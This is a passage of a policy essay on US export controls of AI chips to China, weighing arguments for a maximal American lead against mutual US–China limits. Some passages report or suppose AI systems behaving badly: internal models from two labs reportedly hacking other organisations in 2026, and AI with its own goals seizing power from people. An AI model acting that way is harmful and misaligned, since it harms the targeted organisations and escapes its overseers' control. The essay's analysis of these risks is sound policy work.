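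The headquarters test still let Chinese companies rent chips that others owned. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers such rentals above a threshold of 12 million TPP per data centre, or about 760 H100s. The diffusion framework would have allowed around 50,000 for an entire middle-group country. BIS adds linked data centres together, so operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites. Operators that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

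The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's headquarters are in the United States. BIS considers these countries likely places for chips to be diverted. For chip factories, the rule tightened an existing presumption that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip unless evidence shows otherwise. It also formally cancelled most of the diffusion framework, including the control on model weights.

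### The bills before Congress

Many members of Congress think the rules are still too loose and are trying to put stricter ones into law through the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of that bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House has also passed a separate bill extending export controls to remote access, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, an Associated Press story (ABC News, 2026).

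Three chip measures are set to join the final text. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also restrict remote access. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make sure exported AI chips are tracked by location or inventory. The MATCH Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment within 150 days, and require companies such as the Dutch firm ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

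When congressional leaders moved in July to add chip measures to the annual defence bill, Beijing condemned the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The last important holdout in Congress was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that he first signalled his support on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law if they stay in the bill.

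Such a law would limit the president's control over the rules, which BIS has so far been able to tighten or loosen whenever the president wished. A president who had offered Beijing Blackwell chips in a negotiation would have to wait for the ban to expire or ask Congress to change it.

### A test of purpose

Officials' stated goals are weak evidence of a rule's purpose, so it helps to compare the rules a government would write to keep a lead with those it would write to reduce shared risk.

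A government that wanted only the largest possible lead over a rival would restrict chips according to how powerful they are, regardless of the buyer. It would keep that limit fixed as its own chips improved, accept no limit at home, and serve domestic customers first. It would not allow the rival more chips however the rival behaved, because even a careful rival would be stronger with more chips.

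A government that wanted to reduce risks to both countries would write quite different rules. It might offer advanced chips to any Chinese laboratory that let outside experts test its models before release, and hold American laboratories to the same requirement. It would exempt chips for safety research, perhaps in a data centre that both countries' researchers could use. It would also want a way to check how China used the chips, and would let China check how the United States used its own.

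The table applies this test to the main rules and reversals. The last column records payments and trade concessions, which belong to neither aim.

| Rule or reversal | Effect on China's access to compute | Matching US limit | Relief for safer AI conduct | Exemption for safety work | Checks on use | Money or trade terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 rule | Tightens | No | No | No | Inspectors check who received goods | No |
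| October 2023 rule | Tightens | No | No | No | No | No |
| December 2024 rule | Tightens | No | No | No | No | No |
| Diffusion framework, January 2025 (never enforced) | Tightens | No | Only outside China | No | Security standards, outside China | No |
| H20 licence requirement, April 2025 | Tightens | No | No | No | No | No |
| H20 reversal, July–August 2025 | Loosens | No | No | No | No | 15% of revenue; rare-earth magnets |
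| Suspension of the ownership rule, November 2025 | Loosens | No | No | No | No | Chinese relief on rare earths |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Loosens, up to half of US shipments | No | No; buyers must screen users | No | Lab tests of the chips; lists of remote users | 25% for the US government |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Tightens | No | No | Exception for recommender systems | Operators must identify users | No |

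None of the rules in the table places a matching limit on the United States, and none offers China relief for handling AI more safely. The 2026 remote-access rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show people.

Several rules involve checks, but American officials use them to look for diverted chips. Under the 2022 rule, BIS threatened to add companies to restricted lists if their government blocked its inspectors. The Chip Security Act would extend these checks to exported chips around the world. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a committee version from March that allows "periodic" on-site audits as one of several security mechanisms. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, makes the sensible objection that a company with notice of an inspection can move the evidence, which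 is why nuclear inspectors value surprise. Even surprise audits would show only that chips were where they should be, not whether a laboratory was using them for a reckless experiment.

Export controls are arguably one-sided by nature, and a government can pursue shared safety through diplomacy instead. American officials did talk to Beijing about AI while the controls were in force. But BIS could also have offered Chinese laboratories chips in exchange for safety commitments, and it never did. It has used conditions in other cases. The diffusion framework offered more chips to foreign companies that accepted security standards. On the day of the first rule, BIS also took nine companies off its Unverified List, a watch list for buyers it cannot check, because they had met its requirements.

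The test covers only how officials designed the rules, not their effects. A rule designed purely for advantage might still make both countries safer.

### What officials said, and what they traded

Officials have most often justified the chip rules by citing military use, which explains the rules up to January 2025 fairly well but the H200 rule badly. In 2022 BIS restricted sales to the whole country because it thought exporters could not reliably tell civilian buyers from military ones, but in 2026 it asked exporters to certify that their customers were not military. Either Chinese companies had become easier to tell apart, for which BIS offered no evidence, or officials had decided to accept the military risk for some other benefit.

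Human rights has become a less prominent reason for the chip rules. In 2022, BIS cited human rights and China's surveillance of its citizens among its reasons for the presumption of denial. A rule aimed mainly at surveillance would have singled out police forces and their suppliers, because much surveillance software runs on chips well below the threshold. In the background to the H200 rule, BIS justified the change by citing American leadership and "technological superiority" and didn't mention human rights.

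Maintaining US leadership is the longest-lasting reason given for the chip rules. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress stated that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science and technology. BIS cited that passage when it tightened the rules in 2023, and it cited leadership in AI when it loosened them in 2026. Officials have therefore used the same reason to justify both withholding chips from China and selling them, depending on whether they thought the US lead rested on China's shortage of chips or its dependence on American ones.

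Revenue is a newer motive. The 15 and 25 percent payments raise money for the government, but they don't make a chip any less useful to a weapons designer. If the government believed the H20 was too dangerous to sell in April, a payment from Nvidia would not have made it safe in August. The payments may also conflict with the Constitution's ban on export taxes. The administration partly avoided that problem with the H200 by charging a tariff when the chip enters the United States.

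Trade bargaining explains several decisions that neither keeping a lead nor reducing shared risk can explain. The clearest recent case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. BIS began investigating in 2024. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to the company. ABC News reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The Commerce and Justice departments responded with a joint statement listing the steps they had taken, including on-site checks with Singapore's police.

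Domestic politics probably helped produce the remote-access rule soon afterwards. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. In its announcement of the rule, BIS stated, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the text. Trump left for Asia the day after the announcement, expecting to meet Xi for the third time that year.

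On this record, the rules from October 2022 to January 2025 consistently aimed to keep the US ahead of China. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 and the November 2026 remote-access rule appear to have the same aim. The H200 rule combines keeping a smaller lead with raising revenue. On their face, the H20 reversal and the suspension of the ownership rule neither preserve the lead nor reduce shared risk, unless one accepts Lutnick's argument that dependence on American chips preserves the lead.

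None of the rules was designed to reduce the risks the two countries share. The suspension of the ownership rule comes closest in form, because each government lifted a restriction in exchange for the other doing the same. But the deal covered minerals and company ownership, and it committed neither government to anything on AI safety.

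## The case for the largest possible lead

When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Some people concluded that chips mattered less than they had thought and that the export controls had failed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued the opposite a week later in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*.

He argues that a laboratory that finds a way to get a $10 million result for $5 million will usually still spend $10 million or more, because a better model is worth so much. Cheaper training therefore makes each chip more useful, so a shortage of chips does more harm to a country that has one.

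Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips, which American companies would certainly have. If China had them too, the result would be what he called a bipolar world. He didn't expect it to stay balanced, because China could put more of its talent and money into military uses of AI and, with its large industrial base, might take a commanding lead in everything. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a while. Because AI can help build better AI, this temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei thought well-enforced export controls were the most important factor in determining which outcome occurred.

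### The premises

The fullest statement of the argument came from Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, who testified to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. His first premise is that AI will decide which country is stronger. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, points out that China's manufacturing and defence industries are more than twice the size of America's, and that it can build over 200 times as much shipping. On this view, the United States needs better AI to make up for these disadvantages, and a slight lead is not enough because equality in AI would leave it behind overall.

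Chhabra also points out the main weakness in this premise, which is that the United States could build the best models and still lose if its companies and armed forces were slow to use them. Chip controls do nothing to speed up adoption at home.

The second premise is that the Chinese Communist Party would use powerful AI to repress its own people and coerce others. Chhabra cites mass surveillance in Xinjiang, the export of surveillance technology, and laws that can compel Chinese companies to work with the intelligence services. He also describes a cyber espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which hackers backed by the Chinese state attacked about 30 organisations and used AI for 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

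This evidence supports the premise about the party's intentions more strongly than it supports chip denial. Much surveillance needs no advanced chips, and a Chinese chip shortage would not have stopped the hackers, because they used Claude, Anthropic's own model. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the better argument for denial to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in April 2026. He said that a million AI hackers are much more dangerous than a thousand, and that the number a country can run depends on its chips.

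Amodei says in a footnote that he doesn't want to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine, only military dominance. But the policy probably can't separate the two, because both use the same chips. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to sell access to Claude to companies majority-owned by Chinese companies, wherever they operate. Chhabra describes the entrepreneurs and consumers who lose out as victims of the party's system.

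The third premise is that chips are the input the United States can control. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times what the United States added, and it trains far more scientists and engineers. In Chhabra's account, it lags seriously only in compute. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who testified on the same day, quoted Chinese executives who agreed. *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Allen, 2025) quotes DeepSeek's founder as saying that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on chips was. He also said that the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same result.

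Smuggling is the main evidence against this premise. Amodei wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion is hard to hide, and that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total ended up in China. If each chip needs 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, that is between 750,000 and a million chips. Even at $25,000 each, the bottom of the price range Allen gives, 750,000 chips would cost nearly $19 billion. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang, who had long played down smuggling, told senators on 3 December that he believed it was happening.

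Chhabra had already argued that this kind of evidence should be weighed against where the United States would be without the controls. Allen thinks that without them the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. Both are probably right that the controls have deprived China of a great deal of compute. But Amodei's argument depended on the stronger claim that the controls could keep China from getting *millions* of chips, and leaks on this scale make that much less certain.

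The last premise is that any increase in the lead is worth having. Patel argues that no threshold of compute separates a harmless China from a dangerous one, because any additional chip lets a Chinese laboratory train a slightly better model or run a few more copies of it. This is plausible, but it only shows that withholding each chip has some benefit. Whether to withhold it also depends on the disadvantages of doing so, which people who want the United States to win disagree about most sharply.

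### Selling chips to stay ahead

Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, also want an American lead. Bloomberg Law's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025) reports that Sacks called himself a "China hawk" in an interview. But he argued that the way to win a technology race is to have the biggest ecosystem, with the most developers building on your products. He would still have kept the latest chips from China, The Daily Wire reports. Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025) reports that he defended selling China the weaker H20 as a way to take business from Huawei.

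Their argument depends on software. Developers who learn to program Nvidia's chips write code that runs best on them, and other developers build on that code. Huang told Patel that half the world's AI developers are in China and that China contributes more open models than any other country. If those models run best on Nvidia's chips, a company in India or Kenya that adopts one has a reason to buy American hardware. If American companies have to leave China, Huawei can grow in a huge protected market, Chinese developers will tune their models for Huawei's chips, and companies around the world that adopt those models will have a reason to buy Huawei's hardware instead.

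In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He isn't asking for unlimited sales, but the lead he supports is smaller than the one Sullivan or Chhabra wants.

The two routes conflict because a chip good enough to keep Chinese customers away from Huawei is also good enough to help them train better models. Suppose China can make 1 million chips a year, each providing one unit of compute, and Nvidia offers it 500,000 chips that provide two units each. If Chinese factories keep running at full capacity, China's new compute rises from 1 million units to 2 million. If each American chip replaces one Chinese chip, the total still rises to 1.5 million. It falls only if each American chip replaces more than two Chinese ones. So selling almost always narrows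 the American lead in compute at first, and supporters of sales hope that weakening Huawei will widen it again later.

Patel also pressed Huang on having said both that China could make all the chips it needed and that Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's because they were better. Huang replied that people without a better choice take the only one they have. That is true, but if Nvidia's chips are better, selling them gives China something it would otherwise lack.

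Dependence also requires Beijing's cooperation, and Beijing has long treated reliance on American chips as a weakness to fix. Allen argues that if the United States offered China unlimited nuclear submarines, China would buy them, take them apart, and keep paying its own shipyards to build rivals, because it would never expect the offer to last. He adds that China came to dominate solar panels and electric cars without American export controls to provoke it, and that Tesla's Shanghai factory helped train the suppliers that now serve Tesla's competitors.

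Huang answers that cars are a bad comparison because a driver can easily change brands, while software written for one kind of chip ties its users to it. He says this is why Intel's x86 design has lasted for decades. He is right that switching is expensive, but the largest developers can afford it, and Patel noted that Anthropic already runs its models on three companies' chips. An article in Just Security also objects that AI chips are more like generators than utility companies. That fits Chung's preference for leasing compute to Chinese customers over selling them chips.

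Recent sales count against Huang's side of the argument. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that licensed H200 shipments to Chinese customers were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to July, and that Chinese restrictions kept the company from selling all the chips its licences allowed. By the time Trump allowed the sales, Beijing had shifted to encouraging domestic chips, according to an Associated Press story carried in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Huang blames the controls for this.

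The timing does not settle who is right. Allen's best example is YMTC, a Chinese maker of memory chips, which in 2019 put more than 800 people to work removing American technology from its supply chain, before any significant controls applied to it. But it did so because it feared such controls, after the United States had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018. Allen accepts that the controls made China want self-reliance more, but he argues that this did not necessarily bring it about faster, because chipmaking tools are extremely hard to copy.

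Both camps cite the same history as a warning. Huang says American policy on 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, handed leadership to Huawei. Chhabra says Western suppliers filled the gaps in China's technology until Chinese companies were strong enough to push them out.

The deeper disagreement is about when AI will matter most. In February 2025, Amodei told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that Huawei would probably catch up in 10 to 15 years, but that this was "almost irrelevant" because the critical period would come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Someone who expects AI to matter most in 2040 should worry much more about Huawei. Each side also has money at stake, since Nvidia wants Chinese customers and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

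### Relative gains

Late in their argument, Patel said any additional compute would help China, and Huang asked him to admit that any additional sale would help American industry. Both statements can be true, and political scientists spent much of the 1980s and 1990s arguing about what a government should do when a deal helps both sides but helps the rival more.

Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that governments often refuse such deals, and have reason to. No higher authority protects them, so they must worry that a partner who gains more today will use the extra strength against them later. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as

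U = V − k(W − V)

where V is its own gain, W is the partner's gain, and k measures how much it minds the gap. Suppose a sale of chips is worth 4 to the United States and 10 to China. Then U = 4 − 6k, and the sale is worth making only if k is below two-thirds. Grieco expected k to be higher between old enemies than between allies, and higher when the subject is military. The United States and China would have a high k on both counts, so his theory suits the lead-maximisers well.

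Grieco's argument only partly supports the case for the largest possible lead, though. If both sides gain equally, the gap is zero and k makes no difference. An agreement that made each country equally safer from a runaway AI system would pass Grieco's test however much the two distrusted each other.

Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), replied that the relative-gains problem is severe mainly when there are only two states and they care intensely about the gap between them. When there are several, a state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind others that go ahead and trade. This is one reason Chhabra wants the Netherlands, Japan and other allies to match American controls on chipmaking tools. If they don't, their companies take the business and China gets the tools anyway. But advanced AI is close to the two-state case, with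 two leading countries that watch each other closely, so Snidal's reply helps critics of chip denial less than it would in an argument about, say, cars.

Robert Powell argued in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that a gap matters to a state when a rival could turn it into a successful use of force. Suppose China values winning a war at 100 and puts its losses from fighting at 60. Attacking then makes sense only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent, so a deal that raises the chance from 50 to 55 percent makes no difference. If the losses were only 52, the same deal would make attacking worthwhile.

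Powell's argument is the most useful of the three here because it turns a general attitude towards China into a question about whether AI would reduce the losses an attacker expects. As long as both countries have nuclear weapons that would survive an attack, a major war would be enormously destructive, and a modest Chinese gain in compute should not make one more likely. If AI greatly reduced an attacker's expected losses, for example through cyber attacks that could disable an enemy's forces before they responded, small gaps would become dangerous. People who favour the largest possible lead generally expect something like this. But countries can also coerce each other by means far short of war, which do less damage, and there Powell's reasoning supports caution about gaps even if AI does not transform weapons.

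### How much lead, and for how long

The goal of a lead "as large as possible" doesn't specify a size, and the right size depends on what the lead is for. When Schneider asked Amodei how he reconciled export controls with his worries about a race, Amodei said that if the United States were two years ahead, it might spend six months of that time making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead. Export controls appealed to him because they widen the gap without requiring American laboratories to hurry.

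A lead kept as a safety margin doesn't need to be unlimited. Using it that way also means giving some of it up, which a government that values every increment will be reluctant to do. The best reply is that the lead is much shorter than two years. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that DeepSeek had matched American models that were 7 to 10 months older. A six-month pause would have left a lead of one to four months. With so little to spare, people who want only a safety margin and people who want the largest possible lead would support the same chip controls.

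They would disagree later, over the idea of a durable advantage. If the purpose is for democracies to stay permanently ahead, no lead is large enough until China can no longer catch up. A 404 Media critic of Amodei's essay wrote that he would reluctantly choose an American AI dystopia over a Chinese one, but that these were not the only choices. The objection has some force, because the argument relies on American institutions to use an overwhelming advantage well, and the advantage would remove one of the outside checks on them. Chhabra answers that democracies have internal checks, such as courts and individual rights, which the Chinese system lacks. He describes the contest as one between systems of government, and says his concern is not with the Chinese people.

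To keep its lead, a laboratory must also improve at least as fast as its followers, and it pulls further ahead only if its better AI speeds up its own research by more than the followers gain from copying. Chhabra complains that Chinese laboratories stay "right on our heels" by distilling American models. If they can do that, a lead in compute produces a much smaller lead in capability. He therefore wants the government to restrict their access to American models as well.

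If the United States cannot keep its lead, it will have given up its influence over China's chip supply for a few years' advantage. The November 2026 rules on rented compute are already both slowing China and weakening that influence. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays and that China is pushing harder for chips of its own.

Amodei and Allen would both accept that drawback. Amodei thinks the years up to 2030 matter so much more than the years after that a lead now is worth almost any later disadvantage. Allen believes China will pursue self-reliance whatever the United States does, so Washington gives up little by making the effort "as expensive and complicated as possible". His argument holds if export controls slow China's chipmakers by denying them tools more than they help them by sending them customers. Controls on tools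 almost certainly pass this test. Controls on finished chips are a closer call, because they deprive Chinese AI laboratories of compute now but also give Huawei the buyers it needs to improve.

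## The case for mutual limits now

A lead in AI is worth having only if the country that holds it can control its AI systems. Advocates of immediate mutual limits doubt that either the United States or China will manage this. They also think that competition leaves less time to make AI safe, and that limits will become harder to agree on and enforce as AI improves. If they are right, the risk both countries face matters more than the size of the US lead.

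### A danger that winning does not remove

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept for the sake of argument their opponents' premises that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is coming soon and that whoever controls it could dominate every other country. AGI here means AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work. The paper still identifies five ways AGI could cause a catastrophe, defined as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. AI with goals of its own could take power from people. A small group could use obedient AI to rule the world. A country that expected to lose the race could start a war to stop its rival. Repeated shocks could wear societies down until they collapsed. People could also hand decisions to machines one at a time, each for sensible reasons, until nobody could take them back.

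Alignment research, which tries to make AI do what its developers intend, directly addresses only the danger of AI with its own goals. A country that won the race and solved alignment would still have to worry about AI's other dangers.

Not everything on this list supports mutual limits, though. Supporters of chip denial also fear that a small group could rule the world, but they expect that group to be in Beijing. Loss of control is the better argument because it would harm both countries, whichever laboratory was at fault.

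In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue mainly from the risk of losing control of AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about this risk. By artificial superintelligence they mean AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, a much narrower definition than that of "super intelligence" in current US documents. They cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear power regulators act on risks hundreds of times smaller.

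How much shared danger would make racing a mistake depends on how bad one thinks a global catastrophe would be compared with Chinese domination. Suppose an American official thinks a catastrophe would be twice as bad. If racing makes Chinese domination 10 percentage points less likely, it is worthwhile only if it makes a catastrophe less than 5 points more likely. For an official who thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad, the limit is 1 point.

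### Less time for safety work

Racing could add to the danger by leaving developers less time to make AI safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable AI stays within the range of capability the developer knows how to handle. Safety research extends that range. Tests can warn a developer that it is near the limit, but the warning is useful only if the developer can then stop, which is hard in a race.

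Supporters of mutual limits also argue that racing gives safety researchers less time to study each generation of AI, so they know less when the next one arrives. Suppose each generation would normally be the best available for twelve months, and racing cuts this to six. After four generations, researchers will have had two years to study and use those systems instead of four.

One reply is that safety research depends on better AI, both as something to study and as a source of labour, so a slower frontier would slow safety work too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that slower development gives researchers more time with AI at every level, including the levels most useful for research. This is a good answer if researchers can use the extra time well, but much weaker if most safety progress comes in the first few months with a new model. Scher and colleagues are more pessimistic about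 handing alignment research to AI, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous.

Some remedies can't be hurried, because parliaments need time to debate laws and two governments need time to negotiate. A race also encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to follow what is happening.

Events in summer 2026 give this argument some support. According to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an essay from the think tank Center for American Progress, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that internal models had hacked other organisations. Both paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking for international efforts to deliberately slow frontier AI development.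 Both companies endorsed the letter, but neither adopted a formal pause. Each seems willing to slow down much further if its competitors do. The episode also shows that companies can pause temporarily without an agreement.

Governments, like companies, are tempted to drop safety rules to move faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice". Governments make it because they believe every extra month of speed is worth more to national security than any oversight. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks this belief depends on three false promises: that the lead will last, that rules slow innovation, and that going faster makes a country safer. He answers the third by arguing that without rules the same tools reach everyone, giving hostile states better means of spreading disinformation and small groups help with biological weapons.

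Abiri's evidence that rules need not slow companies down comes largely from environmental law, where economists have found that regulation does little harm to competitiveness. That evidence supports rules on testing and disclosure, but it has little bearing on a cap on compute, which would slow companies down on purpose. Abiri is also arguing against deregulation at home, and a government could deny China chips while regulating its own laboratories strictly. Amodei hopes a lead will make something close to this possible.

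### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that officials find it hard to imagine that their own defences might frighten an innocent country. It quotes a 1949 exchange in which a senator asked the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, whether any country that wasn't planning aggression had reason to fear the new NATO treaty. Acheson answered that anyone who objected should remember the Bible's warning that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth".

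The security dilemma, as Jervis describes it, is that many of the things a country does to make itself safer make other countries less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy that could do this could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. British leaders saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at them, and often forgot that Germany's trade and colonies had long been vulnerable to the British navy. Each government could sincerely believe that it was only defending itself.

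Jervis thought the dilemma was worse when attacking was easier than defending, and when countries couldn't tell preparations for defence from preparations for attack. When both conditions hold, even a peaceful country has to behave like an aggressor, and he thought Europe before 1914 came close to this. Advanced chips clearly meet the second condition, because the same hardware can protect a power grid or disable one. It is less clear that AI favours attackers. Scher and colleagues think it will in at least some areas, such as biological weapons, and that defenders may be slow to catch up in others.

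American officials have presented chip denial as a defence against Chinese weapons. But a cautious official in Beijing would also see Sullivan's goal of the largest possible lead, Amodei's hope that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage, and rules that restrict civilian companies as well as military ones. He could reasonably conclude that the United States was preparing to dominate China, even if nobody in Washington saw it that way. Chip denial may look worse than the British navy did, because a navy threatens others as a by-product of protecting trade, while chip denial protects Americans by keeping China weaker.

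The fear could become dangerous if the lead grew. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, an essay in a newsletter on AI and education, argues that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the AI projects. The warning comes without direct evidence that Chinese leaders think this way. Bauschard also agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

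Jervis also described the opposite mistake. British governments in the 1930s were so worried about provoking an insecure Germany that they treated Hitler as someone with limited and legitimate grievances. The security dilemma explains how two defensive countries can frighten each other, but it doesn't establish that China is defensive, and Chhabra is sure that it isn't. Jervis's most useful suggestion for a government that doesn't know which kind of rival it faces is inspection, which can give warning even though it can't guarantee that a rival will never turn aggressive.

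### Whether either side would hold back

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a series of scores to explain why two countries might race when neither wants to, and what might persuade them not to race. A higher score means a better result for that country.

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After adding the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
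| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0. Both countries therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. In the bottom row, each country does best to match its rival, whether the rival holds back or races. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if everyone stays at his post, but may each chase a rabbit for fear that the others will. Jervis used the same story to show how states with a common goal can fail to reach it.

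Their doubt about domination seriously challenges the case for a large lead. They think a country might need to be far ahead of a rival to dominate it, not just one step ahead, and that a follower can prevent this by training on the leader's outputs, sabotaging its data centres or stealing its models. Companies' defences against theft generally rate two or three on a five-level scale, where five means withstanding the best-resourced states. Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

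The move from 3 to 5 in the last row has the least support. It reflects the benefits of successful cooperation, but the paper doesn't estimate how likely success is. The paper cautions that only the order of the numbers matters, but the size of the benefit affects how much trust each side needs. If mutual restraint scores 5, holding back is the better choice when the rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If it scores 3.5, that threshold rises to two-thirds.

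Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent stated the usual objection in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that no rival is certain to race, and that a country which races makes its rival more likely to do so. They don't say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. They also argued, in July 2025, that there was no real race yet, because governments were investing little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open to all. That evidence is now badly out of date. Fourteen months later, the Center for American Progress described two races, one between companies and one between countries. The argument that racing makes a rival more likely to race still stands.

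### Why supporters don't want to wait

Scher and colleagues worry that as training methods improve, inspectors will no longer be able to detect dangerous training. They expect the compute needed for a given result to fall to a third every year, close to the CNAS rate, so a dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 40 in five years. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips in one place far more easily than 40, and eventually they would have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider impractical and wrong. A single invention can also cut the compute needed sharply. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold, equal to nearly two years' progress at the usual rate.

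Until someone builds a dangerous model, inspectors mainly have to watch training. After that, they would also have to watch how people use the model. *The Closing Window* describes two ways to do this: detecting forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or confirming that chips run only approved models. Both would be much more intrusive than checking large training runs.

Even a successful pause may become easier to break over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a pause from 2035 to 2040 in which both countries obey the rules but keep building data centres. A secret project could then overtake the frozen frontier in less time the later it started. If a cheater needed twelve months of hidden work at the start of the pause, and the compute it could hide doubled every year, it would need only six weeks after three years. An agreement would therefore have to limit the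 growth of compute or require closer inspections as time passed.

The political argument for acting now is weaker than the technical one. Governments often act only after a scare, and the Center for American Progress thinks the summer's incidents helped create an opening for talks. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was ready for their agreement when they wrote it. They want the text prepared for when leaders are ready.

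### Four kinds of limit

Jervis noted that rivals can cooperate more easily if they split one large bargain into many small ones, so that neither loses much if the other cheats. The proposals for AI, which range from a phone line to a worldwide ban, fit this advice quite well.

Exchanging incident warnings with China would barely reduce the US lead. The Center for American Progress proposes an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns, and suggests that American officials start by explaining how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and answering Chinese questions about it. The United States would give up some secrecy and perhaps suffer some embarrassment. If China never called, Americans would be no worse off than they are now. The two presidents agreed in September to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

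**Shared safety tests** would require slightly more. The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to define a "genuine security threat", as distinct from competition, that would oblige them to slow down. It also proposes a regular working group, a joint statement by the two presidents, and a commitment by both countries to publish their latest research on alignment and control. It would accept publishing some American research even if China published nothing, because Americans benefit when Chinese laboratories build safer models. But techniques that make a model follow instructions reliably also make it more useful, so publishing them could narrow the US lead in capability a little. In November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that testing methods would be shared in a new dialogue in Shenzhen.

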